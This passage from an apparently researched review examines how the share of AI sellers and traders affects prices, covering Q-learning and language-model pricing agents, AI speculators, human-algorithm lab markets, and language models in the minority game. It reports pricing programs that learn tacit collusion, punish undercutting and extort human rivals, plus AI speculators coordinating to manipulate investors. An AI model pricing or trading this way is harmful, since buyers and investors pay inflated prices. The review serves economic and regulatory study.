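| Trigger | 0% or 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | about 90% each |
| Capped matching | anywhere from 0% to 42% | 42%, 42% | 61%, 61% | about 90% each |

Most of the price increase can thus occur at an AI share of one half. The learner raises its price first because it has learned that its rival will follow with an increase of its own. The follower usually benefits more, because it charges less and wins more buyers. A follower that undercuts the learner earns more than its share of the monopoly profit. When the second seller also adopts a learning algorithm, prices rise further if it had been using the best-reply or capped-matching rule. They fall if it had been using either of the other two rules, under which prices were already near the monopoly level. One learner among three sellers, an AI share of one third, is also enough to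 raise prices.

In the last section, a lone adopter lost money and the algorithm had to cross an invasion barrier. Here, a lone Q-learner adapts to its rival and gains, so there is no barrier. Adoption may still stop before every seller adopts. When its rival has already adopted, a seller has a profit gain of 115% if it keeps using the undercut rule but only about 85% if it adopts too, so each seller would rather let the other adopt. With these numbers, Xu's formula for the adoption game gives a stable mixture in which about 74% of sellers adopt.

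Xu also tests whether the change can be undone. When the second adopter goes back to its rule, prices return to their level with one learner, no matter when that seller adopted learning. This means that between one learner and two, prices depend on the current AI share and not on its history, so the change does not meet the persistence condition for tipping. The result could differ under the trigger rule if the last learner also went back to it. Two sellers who both follow that rule stay at whichever price they start from, competitive or monopoly. A single learner could therefore raise the price to the monopoly level, and it would stay there after the learner returned to the rule.

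The simulated followers are unusually easy to lead. They keep the same rule for as long as the learner needs, which can be hundreds of thousands of periods, and the rule takes no account of why their rival's price has risen. The learner also has to be patient. With a weight of 0.5 on the next period's value, it raises its price only 17% of the way against the best-reply rule. Margins at German petrol stations did not rise when only one of two rivals had adopted software, possibly because the competitors were less predictable or the software was less patient.

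### The same AI share with different models

Sellers may also run different kinds of AI. *Who Leads and Who Collects* puts four language-model sellers in a similar market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The models are the cheapest versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. Each seller sees the last 20 periods and its own short notes, is told to maximize long-run profit, and cannot communicate with the others. The study covers 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods each.

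The next table shows the average profit gain over the last 50 periods. In the diagonal cells, all four sellers use the same model. In the other cells, two sellers use one model and two use the other.

| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 72% | 92% | 73% | 35% |
| **Claude** | | 79% | 33% | −4% |
| **DeepSeek** | | | 24% | −11% |
| **GPT** | | | | −15% |

With one seller of each kind, the gain was 2%. The AI share of sellers was 100% in every case, but profits ranged from nearly the full monopoly level to below the competitive level. A negative gain can occur even with high prices. In 14 of the 20 all-GPT runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left the market.

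Mixing models did not reliably make the market more competitive. The average gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Opening prices seem to matter more. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both largely stopped adjusting after about 30 periods, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at a higher level. GPT kept adjusting, and its rivals kept responding. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers reached stable prices, compared with 102 of 120 runs without them. The evidence for any single combination is weak, because most of the effects of mixing disappear after correcting for the number of comparisons. Newer or larger versions of these models may also behave differently.

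The high prices in this study do not look much like the ones that Q-learning sellers defend with punishments. After period 30, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. DeepSeek sellers took advantage of this. In markets with two DeepSeek and two Gemini sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had a profit gain of 87%, while the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 and had a profit gain of 59%. A person who noticed this passivity could undercut too, so even one human seller might earn more than the machines, and several might bring the price down.

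### Choosing the algorithm

In the simulations so far, the experimenter chose the software, but firms would choose it for profit, as in the meta-game described earlier. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* computes that game for two designers of Q-learning programs. Each designer picks one of ten values for each of the learning rate, the rate of experimentation and the weight on the future, which gives 1,000 settings per designer and a million pairs. The authors ran every pair 40 times for 40,000 rounds. The market has seven prices, no costs, and buyers who all go to the cheaper seller. A designer's payoff is the program's average profit over the whole run, including the time it spends learning.

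Only one pair of settings is an equilibrium, meaning neither designer could gain by changing their own settings alone. In it, both designers choose a program that experiments in about 28% of rounds and gives the next round's value a weight of only 0.22. Profit two rounds ahead then counts for about 5% of its value, so the threat of punishment hardly matters. Prices fluctuate and average slightly above the competitive level.

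Designers can earn more by choosing their programs' settings together. In the most profitable pairs, one program learns fast, experiments often and gives a lot of weight to future profits, while the other learns slowly, experiments little and gives future profits little weight. The second program earns more, and at least one designer could profit by changing their own program's settings. The authors conclude that designers would have to coordinate to produce the steady high prices seen in earlier simulations, and regard such coordination as explicit collusion.

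This conclusion depends on which settings designers can choose and how their programs are scored. Designers can choose only constant rates of experimentation, so the game does not directly test the fading experimentation that Calvano and colleagues used. The game also counts profits earned during learning, which favors programs that earn money quickly. When the authors score only the finished strategies, the equilibrium weight on the future rises from 0.22 to 0.99. The authors object that this scoring assumes rivals train together at no cost. A software vendor that trains one program in simulation and sells it to competing firms might come close to meeting that assumption.

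Learning speed therefore matters a lot to a firm that has to learn in the market. At a middle setting, the programs of Calvano and colleagues took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if prices change once an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* cuts this to about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years, with a method called soft actor-critic. This method replaces the table with neural networks, so a profit at one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices. It also learns to experiment less where a good action is clear and more where its estimates are poor.

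The faster programs coordinate less reliably. Their average profit gain over 100 runs was about 30%, below the paper's 40% benchmark for sellers who pick prices uniformly. Testing whether the programs punish price cuts is more informative than the average. The author made one program cut its price for a single period to the level that would earn it the most immediately, and the cut proved unprofitable in 36% of tests. Profitable cuts usually added less than 1% to profit. After only 10,000 periods, 41% of cuts were unprofitable, but prices were then still close to the competitive level, where a seller has little to gain by changing its price.

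Proximal policy optimisation, a different modern method, reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if prices are set hourly. Programs using it charged high prices whatever their rivals did. These prices would harm buyers while they lasted, but any competitor who noticed could undercut the sellers and take many of their customers without provoking a price cut.

Some learning methods cannot sustain high prices against each other. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove this for programs that learn to stop using an action if some other action would have earned more in almost every past period. These include several standard methods, such as multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability toward actions that have done well.

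The proof works by repeated elimination. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the highest available price is about 1.97. Even if its rival charges that much, a seller earns the most in the current period by charging about 1.68. Any higher price would always have earned less than a price of 1.68, so both programs eventually abandon those prices. Once neither charges more than 1.68, the best reply is never above 1.56, and the programs abandon everything higher than that. The limit then falls to 1.51, then to 1.49, and continues toward the competitive price of 1.47. A similar argument eliminates prices that are too low.

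Memory of past prices does not keep prices high, because the result still holds for programs that learn separately for each recent situation. The programs in the proof choose prices based only on immediate profit. The result does not apply to Q-learning, which also takes future profits into account and can therefore choose a smaller profit now to avoid a price war. This is consistent with the drop in profit gain when Calvano and colleagues made their programs give less weight to future profits.

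The theorem requires every seller to use a method from this class, which limits its use in a mixed market. Xu's best-reply rule is equally short-sighted, yet a patient learner led it to raise prices a quarter of the way to the monopoly level. A regulator therefore could not guarantee competitive prices by making only some sellers use safe software. Passing popular tests of good learning does not guarantee competitive prices either. Nisan and Zerah also show that programs can do as well in the long run as the best single fixed price would have done and still hold arbitrarily high prices in a market that buyers cannot leave.

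### Speculators who hold back

Traders can coordinate by trading less. Suppose a share is underpriced by €10 and each thousand shares bought raises the price by €1. Two speculators who know this earn the most together if each buys 2,500 shares, for a profit of €12,500 each. If they compete, each buys about 3,300 shares and earns about €11,100, because the extra buying raises the price they both pay.

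*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a richer version of this market. Several speculators know an asset's true value, and each uses a Q-learning program to trade repeatedly on that knowledge. They face traders who buy and sell at random, investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low, and a market maker who sets the price. The programs cannot communicate, but they learn to trade less aggressively and earn more than they would in competition. The market becomes less liquid, and prices reveal less about the asset's value.

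When random trading is light and prices respond weakly to information, the programs rely on punishment. If an unusually large price movement suggests that one of them has traded too much, they all trade aggressively for a while, which lowers their profits.

The paper proves that, for fully rational speculators in such a market, coordination gets stronger as their number falls, because each has less to gain by deviating. In the €10 example, a speculator that deviates can raise its profit for that round by 12.5% when there are two speculators and by 80% when there are five, since each of the five holds back more. If new AI speculators enter the market, the AI share of order flow may therefore rise while coordination weakens. This need not happen if programs replace human speculators one for one, so a regulator would have to know how many separate speculators there are as well as how much they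 trade.

When random trading is heavy or prices respond strongly to information, punishment no longer sustains coordination, but profits stay high because of a flaw in learning. Large trades have more variable results. A program that has bad luck with a large trade may stop making it and never learn that it was profitable on average. A program that has good luck keeps making large trades until it has bad luck. The speculators therefore end up trading cautiously, which benefits them all. Reducing random trading strengthens coordination by punishment but weakens the coordination that results from this flaw.

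In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this "collusion", pointing out that the study itself rules out agreement, communication and intent. Coordination by punishment still meets the economic definition of tacit collusion, which requires no agreement. Accidental coordination does not, and it may be easier to disrupt, since a speculator with a better algorithm could trade more and take profit from the others.

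Dou and colleagues doubt that anyone would do this. They argue that rivals would respond with better algorithms until little profit remained, so speculators will converge on similarly basic software. But they do not simulate that choice, and all their programs have identical settings. The two designers in the pricing game faced a similar temptation, and when each chose alone, most of the extra profit disappeared. Speculators may find restraint easier if they all build on the same vendor's models, which Dou and colleagues consider common in finance. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports newer work on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

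## Laboratory markets where people face algorithms

People are less patient than the rule-following sellers in Xu's simulations. They experiment, and sometimes care more about beating a rival than about profit. Economists can find out how much these differences matter by paying volunteers to compete with pricing software in a small artificial market. The economists can also set the AI share of sellers directly.

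### Seven mixes of people and algorithms

Werner studied every possible mix of people and Q-learning programs in markets with two and three sellers. The market is the one from the earlier pricing example, with a competitive price of 1 and a monopoly price of 4. Sellers choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5.

Five of the seven mixes included people. The 313 participants, recruited through the University of Düsseldorf, took part online in 2021. They played three games, each with new rivals, which lasted 25, 17 and 11 rounds. Every round had a 5% chance of being the last, which gave people a reason to care about future profits. In mixed markets, participants knew which sellers used an algorithm, but not how it worked or that it had taught itself. The algorithm's profits went to another participant who made no decisions, so anyone who undercut it took money from a person.

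The algorithms learned by playing against each other before the experiment. Werner ran 10 million simulated markets for each market size and chose the program with the best combined score for profit and for being hard to exploit. The score covered every possible combination of last-round prices, which favored programs that could recover from a rival's mistake. The chosen program follows the rule described earlier, which punishes any deviation from the price of 4 by charging 1. Werner then kept it fixed because Q-learning is too slow to learn anything useful in 25 rounds, so only the human participants could adapt during the experiment.

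Werner averaged 1,000 simulation runs for the two mixes without people. The table shows the mean market price (the lowest price on offer) across all three games.

| Number of algorithms | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Three | – | 2.26 |

In duopolies, raising the AI share of sellers from zero to one half made no detectable difference to the price (p = 0.84), but raising it from one half to one brought the price almost to the monopoly level (p < 0.01).

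In triopolies, the first algorithm seems to have lowered the price by more than a quarter, but the evidence is weak. Each of the two averages comes from only seven independent groups of participants, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the algorithm had no effect (p = 0.07). The price increase from one algorithm to two, which raised the AI share from one third to two thirds, was the largest change and is much clearer (p < 0.01). The third algorithm made no detectable difference (p = 0.76).

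These averages hide how much people learned from one game to the next.

| Market | First game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 2.14 | 2.75 | 2.84 |
| Three people | 1.57 | 1.95 | 2.40 |

Pairs of algorithms charged more than pairs of people in every game. Trios of algorithms charged 2.26, which was more than trios of people charged in the first two games, but by the third game there was no difference (p = 0.98). In Werner's six-game versions, people also matched the algorithms from the third game on. Researchers who tested only beginners would have concluded that algorithms raise prices in three-firm markets.

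Adding a third seller also lowered prices more among algorithms than among people. In the last game, prices were 0.44 lower with three people than with two, and 1.72 lower with three algorithms than with two.

### Why one algorithm may lower prices

Suppose Ana and Ben set prices by hand and Carla uses Werner's algorithm. All three charge 4 until Ben cuts his price to 3. Carla's program responds by charging 1. Ana and Ben go back to 4, but the program charges 1 again, because it returns to 4 only after a round in which all three sellers charged 1. To end the punishment, Ana and Ben must both charge 1 in the same round and then return to 4 in the next. If one of them misses either step, the punishment starts again.

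Ana and Ben cannot talk to each other and do not know the rule. Most pairs in their position failed to coordinate. The average price was about 1 after a few rounds and stayed close to that in the later games.

A person who faces only algorithms does not have this problem, because no other person can disrupt the pattern. Werner estimated which strategies such people used in the last game.

| Strategy | Against one algorithm | Against two algorithms |
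|---|---|---|
| Always charge 4 | 61% | 48% |
| Charge 3 when the algorithm is about to charge 4, otherwise 1 | 29% | 29% |
| Always charge 1 | 10% | 22% |

The average price in these markets therefore combines some markets at the monopoly price with others where prices rose and fell every other round or stayed near 1. Most people facing one algorithm made the more profitable choice, which is to always charge 4. Undercutting is more profitable against two algorithms, yet nearly half of the participants cooperated. If everyone facing two algorithms had learned to undercut, the market price would have alternated between 3 and 1, averaging about 2 instead of 2.48.

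A firm might respond by choosing a program that nobody can exploit. Werner tested programs that punished for longer, in markets with one person and two algorithms. Prices were lower in all three games. The programs' strategies were more complicated, and people seem to have had trouble working out how to cooperate with them.

### From seven markets to a population of sellers

A regulator who oversees many small markets will see an average across all the mixes. If a share *x* of sellers use algorithms and sorting is again random, the average price across triopolies is:

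1.86(1 − *x*)³ + 1.32 × 3*x*(1 − *x*)² + 2.48 × 3*x*²(1 − *x*) + 2.26*x*³

When 20% of sellers use algorithms, for example, 51% of triopolies have no algorithm, 38% have one, 10% have two and 1% have three, and the average price is 1.72. The table applies this arithmetic to Werner's means, so it illustrates what they would imply and is not an experimental result. The last column replaces 1.86, the average for three people over all games, with the 2.40 they reached in their last game.

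| AI share (of sellers) | Duopolies | Triopolies | Triopolies with experienced people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.48 | 1.86 | 2.40 |
| 10% | 2.52 | 1.75 | 2.14 |
| 20% | 2.58 | 1.72 | 1.99 |
| 30% | 2.67 | 1.75 | 1.94 |
| 50% | 2.92 | 1.94 | 2.01 |
| 70% | 3.26 | 2.17 | 2.18 |
| 90% | 3.71 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 100% | 3.97 | 2.26 | 2.26 |

In duopolies, the average price only rises as the AI share grows. In triopolies, it falls until the AI share reaches 19% and returns to its starting level at 43%, so evidence from early adoption would again mislead.

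The average changes smoothly at both 19% and 43%, so neither is a critical share. They are not forecasts either, because the dip depends on the weakly supported difference between 1.86 and 1.32. If one algorithm had no effect, the average would rise from the start. The dip also depends on random sorting, since the average would climb steadily from 1.86 to 2.26 if all three sellers in a market always adopted together.

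The average of 2.26 for all-algorithm markets is not quite comparable with the averages for mixed markets. It comes from 1,000 trios of algorithms that trained separately, many of which never learned to hold a high price. The mixed markets used one program chosen for its quality, and three copies of that program would keep the price at 4. With 4 in place of 2.26, the average would reach its lowest point at 17% and recover at 35%.

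Experience changes the result more. In the last column, the price falls until a third of sellers have adopted algorithms and never returns to 2.40, so algorithms lower triopoly prices at every AI share. But only the all-human markets in this column are adjusted for experience, which would also change prices in the mixed ones. People who learned to exploit two algorithms would push prices down further, and pairs of people who learned to reset a single algorithm would push them up.

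### Programs that forgive and programs that extort

In *Hybrid Collusion*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) also replaced one of three human sellers with a program, and prices rose. Their 429 participants could choose only two prices, 100 or 60. Each seller earned 800 if all three charged 100, and 480 if all three charged 60. A seller who alone charged 60 earned 1,440.

The program used a version of tit-for-tat, which means doing whatever the other side did last. It started with the high price, then chose it with a probability equal to the share of its rivals who had just done so. If one of two rivals had charged the high price, for example, the program charged it half the time. The program does not count toward the AI share because it was a fixed rule written by the experimenters, but it is worth comparing with Werner's frozen algorithm, which also followed a fixed rule during the experiment.

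Some participants knew whether a program was present, and others knew only that there was a 50% chance of one. The table shows how often sellers chose the high price in rounds 6 to 19, averaged over three games.

| Market | Without program | With program |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers, presence uncertain | 18.7% | 33.7% |
| Three sellers, presence known | 26.2% | 28.2% |
| Four sellers, presence known | 16.5% | 19.1% |

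When people were unsure whether they faced a program, its presence clearly increased cooperation. By the third game, sellers chose the high price 51% of the time with the program and 22% without it. The effect is also statistically significant from the second game onward if the two groups of three-seller markets are pooled. It is not significant among people who knew they faced a program, or in markets with four sellers.

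The two rules respond very differently when rivals raise their prices again. If Ana and Ben both return to the high price after Ben's cut, the tit-for-tat program does the same in the next round, while Werner's algorithm keeps charging 1. If only Ana returns to the high price, the tit-for-tat program still follows half of the time.

Normann and Sternberg attribute the increase to a lower risk for a seller who charges the high price first. Suppose Ana thinks that each human rival is equally likely to cooperate or not. With two human rivals, the chance that both cooperate is one in four. If a reliably cooperative program replaces one of them, the chance rises to one in two. Under the paper's assumptions, Ana will then take the risk if she values the next round's profit at least 81% as much as this round's, compared with 89% when all her rivals are people. The program's milder punishment also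 makes cheating slightly more tempting, but the lower risk seems to have mattered more.

The programs' rules probably do not explain the whole difference between the experiments. With two prices instead of six, people had fewer ways to miscoordinate, which may have made it easier to recover from a price cut.

The program raised average profits, but its owner earned significantly less than the other sellers because it kept offering the high price to rivals who undercut it. Each seller would therefore prefer that someone else adopt it first. But an adopter does not have to earn less than its rivals.

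In *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a program earned more than its human rival while leading that person to cooperate. Two sellers choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In ordinary competition each earns 40 a round, and the most they can each earn by restricting output together is 69. The program sets its output to keep its gain above 40 at about 1.3 times the person's, so anything the person does to earn more raises the program's earnings by a larger amount.

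Forty people each played 600 rounds against this program. In the last 200 rounds, the typical person produced the smallest amount allowed and earned 65 a round, while the program earned 70. The price was 558, compared with 20 under ordinary competition. Zhou and colleagues report that reaching this outcome took about 400 rounds, whereas pairs of people in an earlier experiment needed about 800 to reach a similar one.

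In duopolies where half of the sellers used an algorithm, Werner's barely changed the price, but this program raised it almost to the monopoly level. No single critical share can therefore apply to all pricing software, even in markets of the same size.

The extorting program has trouble spreading because it is built to take the larger share of any gain. Two copies facing each other can't both do that, so neither gains anything and both sellers are left with the competitive profit of 40. The program does best while few sellers use it, and it would more likely end up in a stable mixture than take over. It also depends on patient opponents. The participants knew they would face the same fixed program for 600 rounds, and most took hundreds of rounds to give in.

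### When people choose whether to adopt

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided who would use a program. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* lets participants decide, using Werner's duopoly and the same algorithm. Three groups of 100 people each played five games with changing opponents. Before each game, people in one group could let the algorithm set their prices for the whole game. People in another could ask it for recommendations, which they were free to ignore. The third group had no algorithm. Everyone practiced against the algorithm first, and the groups that could use it saw what sellers had earned with and without it in Werner's experiment.

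When both sellers handed their pricing to an algorithm, the price was 4 in every round. After the first game, however, both sellers did this in only about a quarter of the markets in that group, and in about half only one did. The study's fitted trend shows adoption falling from about 64% in the first game to about 44% in the fifth.

| Group | Average price, first game | Average price, fifth game |
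|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations | 2.09 | 2.22 |

The option to delegate raised prices at first but lowered them by the end. People without the algorithm learned to cooperate, while people who could delegate became less cooperative.

Mixed markets seem to be the main cause. Only 27% of the people who faced an algorithm cooperated with it throughout. In 35% of mixed markets, people repeatedly undercut the algorithm, waiting out the punishment each time. Participants who had adopted the algorithm earned 21 a round in those markets, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets. The undercutters also earned less than they could have, since cooperation would have earned them 120 a round and a perfectly executed cycle of undercutting only 105. Because they had practiced against the algorithm and knew that cooperation was more profitable,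 the study attributes their behavior to a desire to do better than their opponent.

The next table gives a seller's average profit per round in the full-delegation group.

| | Rival delegates | Rival sets prices by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Seller delegates | 120 | 57 |
| Seller sets prices by hand | 95 | 50 |

By these averages, a seller earned more by delegating, whether or not the rival did, so there was no invasion barrier. Yet adoption fell, although replicator dynamics would predict that everyone ends up delegating.

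One likely reason is that people compared themselves with their opponent. An adopter in a mixed market earned 57 and saw the other seller earn 95. Many adopters also had bad results that don't show up in the averages. In the first game, 59% of adopters who faced a person earned less than the average seller in a market where nobody delegated.

The figure of 50 for markets without an adopter is also surprisingly low. People in the group without the algorithm charged 2.77 on average, or about 83 a round for each seller. Those who chose not to delegate may have been more competitive, and many opened each game by testing whether their rival was an algorithm, which could spoil cooperation with a human. If pairs of non-adopters had earned 83, the formula given earlier would put the invasion barrier at 51%. Before choosing, participants saw profits from Werner's experiment, which imply a barrier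 of 18%.

Adoption started above both values and still declined. Pushing the AI share past an invasion barrier does not guarantee further growth, because people may not respond to average profits.

On average, 82% of sellers adopted recommendations, compared with 53% for full delegation. Yet prices were lowest in the recommendation group. When the algorithm recommended a price of 1 to punish a deviation, people charged a higher price 32% to 43% of the time. Since the algorithm returns to a price of 4 only after both sellers have charged 1, these attempts to be generous prolonged the punishment. In mixed markets, it lasted about three rounds on average, when one would have been enough.

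Counting software subscriptions would have given a very high AI share in this group, although people often overruled the software. To predict prices, an authority would also need to know how often sellers follow the software's advice.

Firms tied to a software contract may be slower to abandon an algorithm than these participants were. They also face the same competitors for years, whereas the participants met someone new in each game. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that adoption will continue until prices jump, because high prices in this duopoly required both sellers to delegate, and mixed markets discouraged them from delegating.

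### People and robots in asset markets

Researchers have also let people trade against software, usually called robots. Cartlidge and Cliff (2018), in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*, trace the first such experiments to an IBM team in 2001. In every experiment, the team's robots earned a larger share of the available profit than people did, and prices in the mixed markets converged less well to the level predicted from supply and demand.

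In 2012, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues argued from stock-price records that markets change abruptly at timescales below about one second. At those speeds, people can no longer react, so robots trade only with each other, and prices are prone to tiny crashes and spikes. This proposed change, which became known as the robot phase transition, would be a tipping point in trading speed. It need not coincide with a tipping point in the share of AI participants.

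Cartlidge and Cliff, in *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, looked for this transition in the laboratory. They ran 24 ten-minute markets and discarded one because a participant's screen crashed. Each market had six people and six robots, with three buyers and three sellers of each kind, so the AI share of participants was always one half. Every person had a robot counterpart with the same orders to fill. The robots learned from recent trades and adjusted their bids. The researchers varied how long the robots paused between actions from one market to another.

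If traders pair up regardless of type, about half of all trades should be between two people or two robots.

| Robots' pause between actions | Trades between traders of the same type |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 47.5% |
| 5 seconds | 53.5% |
| 1 second | 54.2% |
| 0.1 seconds | 58.5% |

Only the figure for the fastest robots is significantly above one half. The market began to split into two groups as the robots got faster, but gradually. Even with the fastest robots, more than 40% of trades were between a person and a robot. This change was less abrupt than the transition described by the Government Office for Science, which commissioned the experiment for the British government. It describes a sudden change to a market in which people cannot take part.

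The experiment could have missed a sharper change. The robots' pauses ended early whenever they received a new order or a trade took place, so the slow robots were often faster than their set pauses. Each trader could only buy or only sell, which ruled out the rapid crashes and spikes that Johnson and colleagues had described. At every robot speed, trading prices ended up within about 1% of the level predicted by supply and demand.

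Cartlidge and Cliff left the effect of changing the proportion of robots to future research. An experiment to test it would need a benchmark that rises with that proportion. If robots make up a share *s* of both buyers and sellers and pairing is random, *s*² of trades are between two robots, which is 25% when half of the traders are robots and 81% when 90% are. Most trades in a market could therefore come to be between robots without any change in how the robots behave. To show tipping, the experiment would have to find more trades between robots than this formula predicts, or a jump in some other outcome, such as the size of price swings.

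Traders can also choose their own level of automation. In the University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, participants could start, stop and replace a set of robots while still trading by hand. The experiment used a type of market that reliably produces price bubbles, and the bubbles were as large and frequent as in sessions with only manual trading. But in the early periods, the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, and there were flash crashes and sudden price surges that did not occur under manual trading.

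Feldman and Friedman (2008) added people to a simulated market of robots that was already prone to bubbles and crashes. Inexperienced people tended to make markets of 10 traders less stable but had little effect in markets of 30. Experienced people had little effect at either size. The human traders earned less than the robots overall, but more in the periods with the most crashes.

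## Games played by populations of language models

Laboratory markets need paid volunteers, so researchers have tried only a few mixes of people and software. Games played only by language models cost much less, and the experimenter can change the mix of agents one at a time. Because every participant in these games is an AI, the experimenter varies the share of one kind of agent, such as those that run a stronger model or have instructions to deceive.

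### When the less crowded side wins

In each round of the minority game, an odd number of players choose between two sides at the same time, and the side with fewer players wins. The game grew out of the economist Brian Arthur's puzzle about the El Farol bar, which is worth visiting only on nights when most people stay home. It models competition for any opportunity that becomes less valuable as more people pursue it. For example, the first few buyers of an underpriced share get a bargain, but their orders push the price up until the share is no longer underpriced.

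The players as a group always lose. At most five of 11 players can win a round, so if a win pays 1 and a loss costs 1, the best possible average is −0.09. If all players flip coins, the average is −0.25. They can easily do worse if they all reason the same way. For example, if they all conclude that side B will be empty, they all go there and lose.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) uses the game to study what a stronger model is worth once competitors run it too. The calculation has two groups of players. One group, the crowd, runs a weaker model and leans toward one side, say A, after a given sequence of results. Each member picks A with probability ½ + *e*, so *e* measures how predictable the crowd is. The other group runs a stronger model that detects the lean and picks B with probability *q*, so *q* measures how reliably it opposes the crowd.

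On average, a member of the crowd adds (½ + *e*) − (½ − *e*) = 2*e* net votes to side A. A player with the stronger model adds *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 net votes to side B. If a fraction *f* of all players run the stronger model, the net pull toward A per player is:

2*e*(1 − *f*) − (2*q* − 1)*f*

As long as this is positive, A is the crowded side and B wins, so the stronger model profits. The two pulls cancel at the critical share, which Chong and colleagues call f\*:

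critical share = 2*e* / (2*e* + 2*q* − 1)

With *e* at 0.1 and *q* at 0.8, the critical share is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. If 25 of 100 players run the stronger model, 5 of them choose A and 20 choose B. In the crowd of 75, 45 choose A and 30 choose B, so each side has 50.

The critical share falls as the stronger model improves, to 0.17 if that model opposes the crowd every time. It also falls as the crowd gets harder to predict, to 0.14 if *e* is 0.05 instead of 0.1. The derivation doesn't require the crowd to be software, so if the crowd were people and the other group were language-model traders, the formula would give a critical AI share of participants. Human traders who learned to vary their behavior would lower that share.

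### An edge that reverses or an edge that shrinks

Above the critical share, the outcome depends on how the agents with the stronger model treat each other. They may herd, meaning that each keeps opposing the crowd as if no one else were doing so. With 50 of 100 players running the stronger model, 40 of them go to B and join 20 from the crowd. B is now the crowded side, so the agents with the stronger model lose 0.6 a round on average, while the crowd gains 0.2.

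The agents with the stronger model may instead share the winning side. B can hold just under half of the players and still win. The crowd takes 20 of those places, which leaves room for about 30 of the agents. The other 20 lose on A. These agents then earn 0.2 a round on average, and the crowd loses 0.2. No player on A can gain by moving, since one more player would put B in the majority. But some agents must take the losing places, so they would need some way to take turns.

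The next table shows the stronger model's edge (its average payoff minus the crowd's) in a large population with *e* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.8.

| Share of players with the stronger model | Edge if they herd | Edge if they share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 30% | −0.8 | +0.67 |
| 50% | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| 90% | −0.8 | +0.22 |

The stronger model would also spread differently in the two cases. Under replicator dynamics, if its users herded, adoption would grow from the first user and stabilize at about 25%, because further adopters would lose. If its users shared the winning side, the model would keep spreading until almost everyone had it, although by then it would earn them almost nothing.

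### A pilot with eleven agents

Chong and colleagues tested these predictions in a small pilot. Some of the 11 agents ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest ran the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All received the same neutral prompt, which listed the last three winning sides and the agent's own recent results, but not which models the other agents ran. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the analysis uses the last 50.

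| Agents running Pro | Share of agents | Pro's payoff | Flash-Lite's payoff | Edge | Herding prediction | Sharing prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 18% | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 27% | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | 55% | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The results match the herding prediction. A lone Pro agent lost less than its rivals, two or three had no advantage, and six lost far more than the Flash-Lite agents they outnumbered. When all 11 agents ran Pro, each lost 0.40 a round, considerably worse than flipping coins, compared with 0.26 when all 11 ran Flash-Lite.

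Chong and colleagues estimated *e* at 0.039 from the games without Pro agents and *q* at 0.737 from the games with one, which gives a predicted critical share of 0.14. The measured edge shrank to 0.05, the cutoff they had chosen as close enough to zero, at a share of 0.13. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the prediction has a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.25. The measured threshold is 0.17 if the edge must reach exactly zero. Each row of the table rests on two or three games, and the lone agent's edge of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13. The loss with six agents is better supported, since it appeared in both games.

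A pilot of this size also cannot show whether the edge disappears suddenly. In theory, the edge drops in a single step only in a very large population. With 11 players, random variation would turn that step into a gradual decline, and the edge would be similar on either side of the threshold.

### Does the stronger model read the crowd?

Most of these results could be explained more simply if Pro agents share a rule that has nothing to do with the crowd, such as "pick the side that lost last time". Six agents out of 11 are a majority, so they would lose whichever side they lean toward. Chong and colleagues calculate an edge of −0.28 for six agents with such a rule, almost the same as the −0.30 that herding predicts.

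The two explanations differ most for a lone agent, which should have an edge of 0.10 if it predicts the crowd's lean and 0.01 if it does not. The measured edge of 0.11 is closer to the first figure, but both are within the margin of error. Pro chose against the crowd's lean in 54% of cases, about midway between the 60% expected if it predicts the lean and the 50% expected if it ignores it. The loss at high shares may therefore have little to do with Pro's greater ability, and a weaker model whose copies acted just as much alike might lose as much.

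However, agents running the same model do not necessarily make similar choices. The choices of two Pro agents had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25 in the mixed games, while the correlation for two Flash-Lite agents was never above 0.02. A regulator who counted only how many traders use each model would miss this difference.

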